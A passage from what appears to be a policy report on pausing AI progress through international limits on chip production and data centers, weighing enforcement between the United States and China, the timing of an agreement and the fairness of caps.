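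Forethought leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. It acknowledges that progress through better methods may produce AI that is harder to understand, and that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Its best argument is that governments that begin with few chips can add more later, whereas reversing a buildup would mean destroying valuable data centers. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves, even if research continued.

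Limits on producing compute are possible because a few companies are behind its growth, and governments that controlled them could slow it quickly. A production limit can therefore work even in a fast-growing industry, though fast growth makes a limit on use fragile. Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or restrain most other countries. Without such enforcement, they think a deal between the two would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

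The opportunity for an agreement won't last indefinitely. At the current pace, the stock of chips that it would have to monitor or remove doubles every nine months. Control over the chip supply will also weaken if China develops its own advanced lithography machines. The chip factories are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that would have to give up a large part of their export income under an agreement.

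The parties would also disagree about which limit is fair. Halting chip production in late 2026 would preserve an American lead of about ten to one, so China would probably want something in return. Capping each country's total chips at China's present level would require the United States to give up about 90 percent of its compute.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). That objection is strongest against a limit on use, which depends on what happens inside Chinese data centers. It is weaker against a production limit, because Chinese designers supply only about 3 percent of new compute, so nearly all growth in compute would stop even if China broke its promise.
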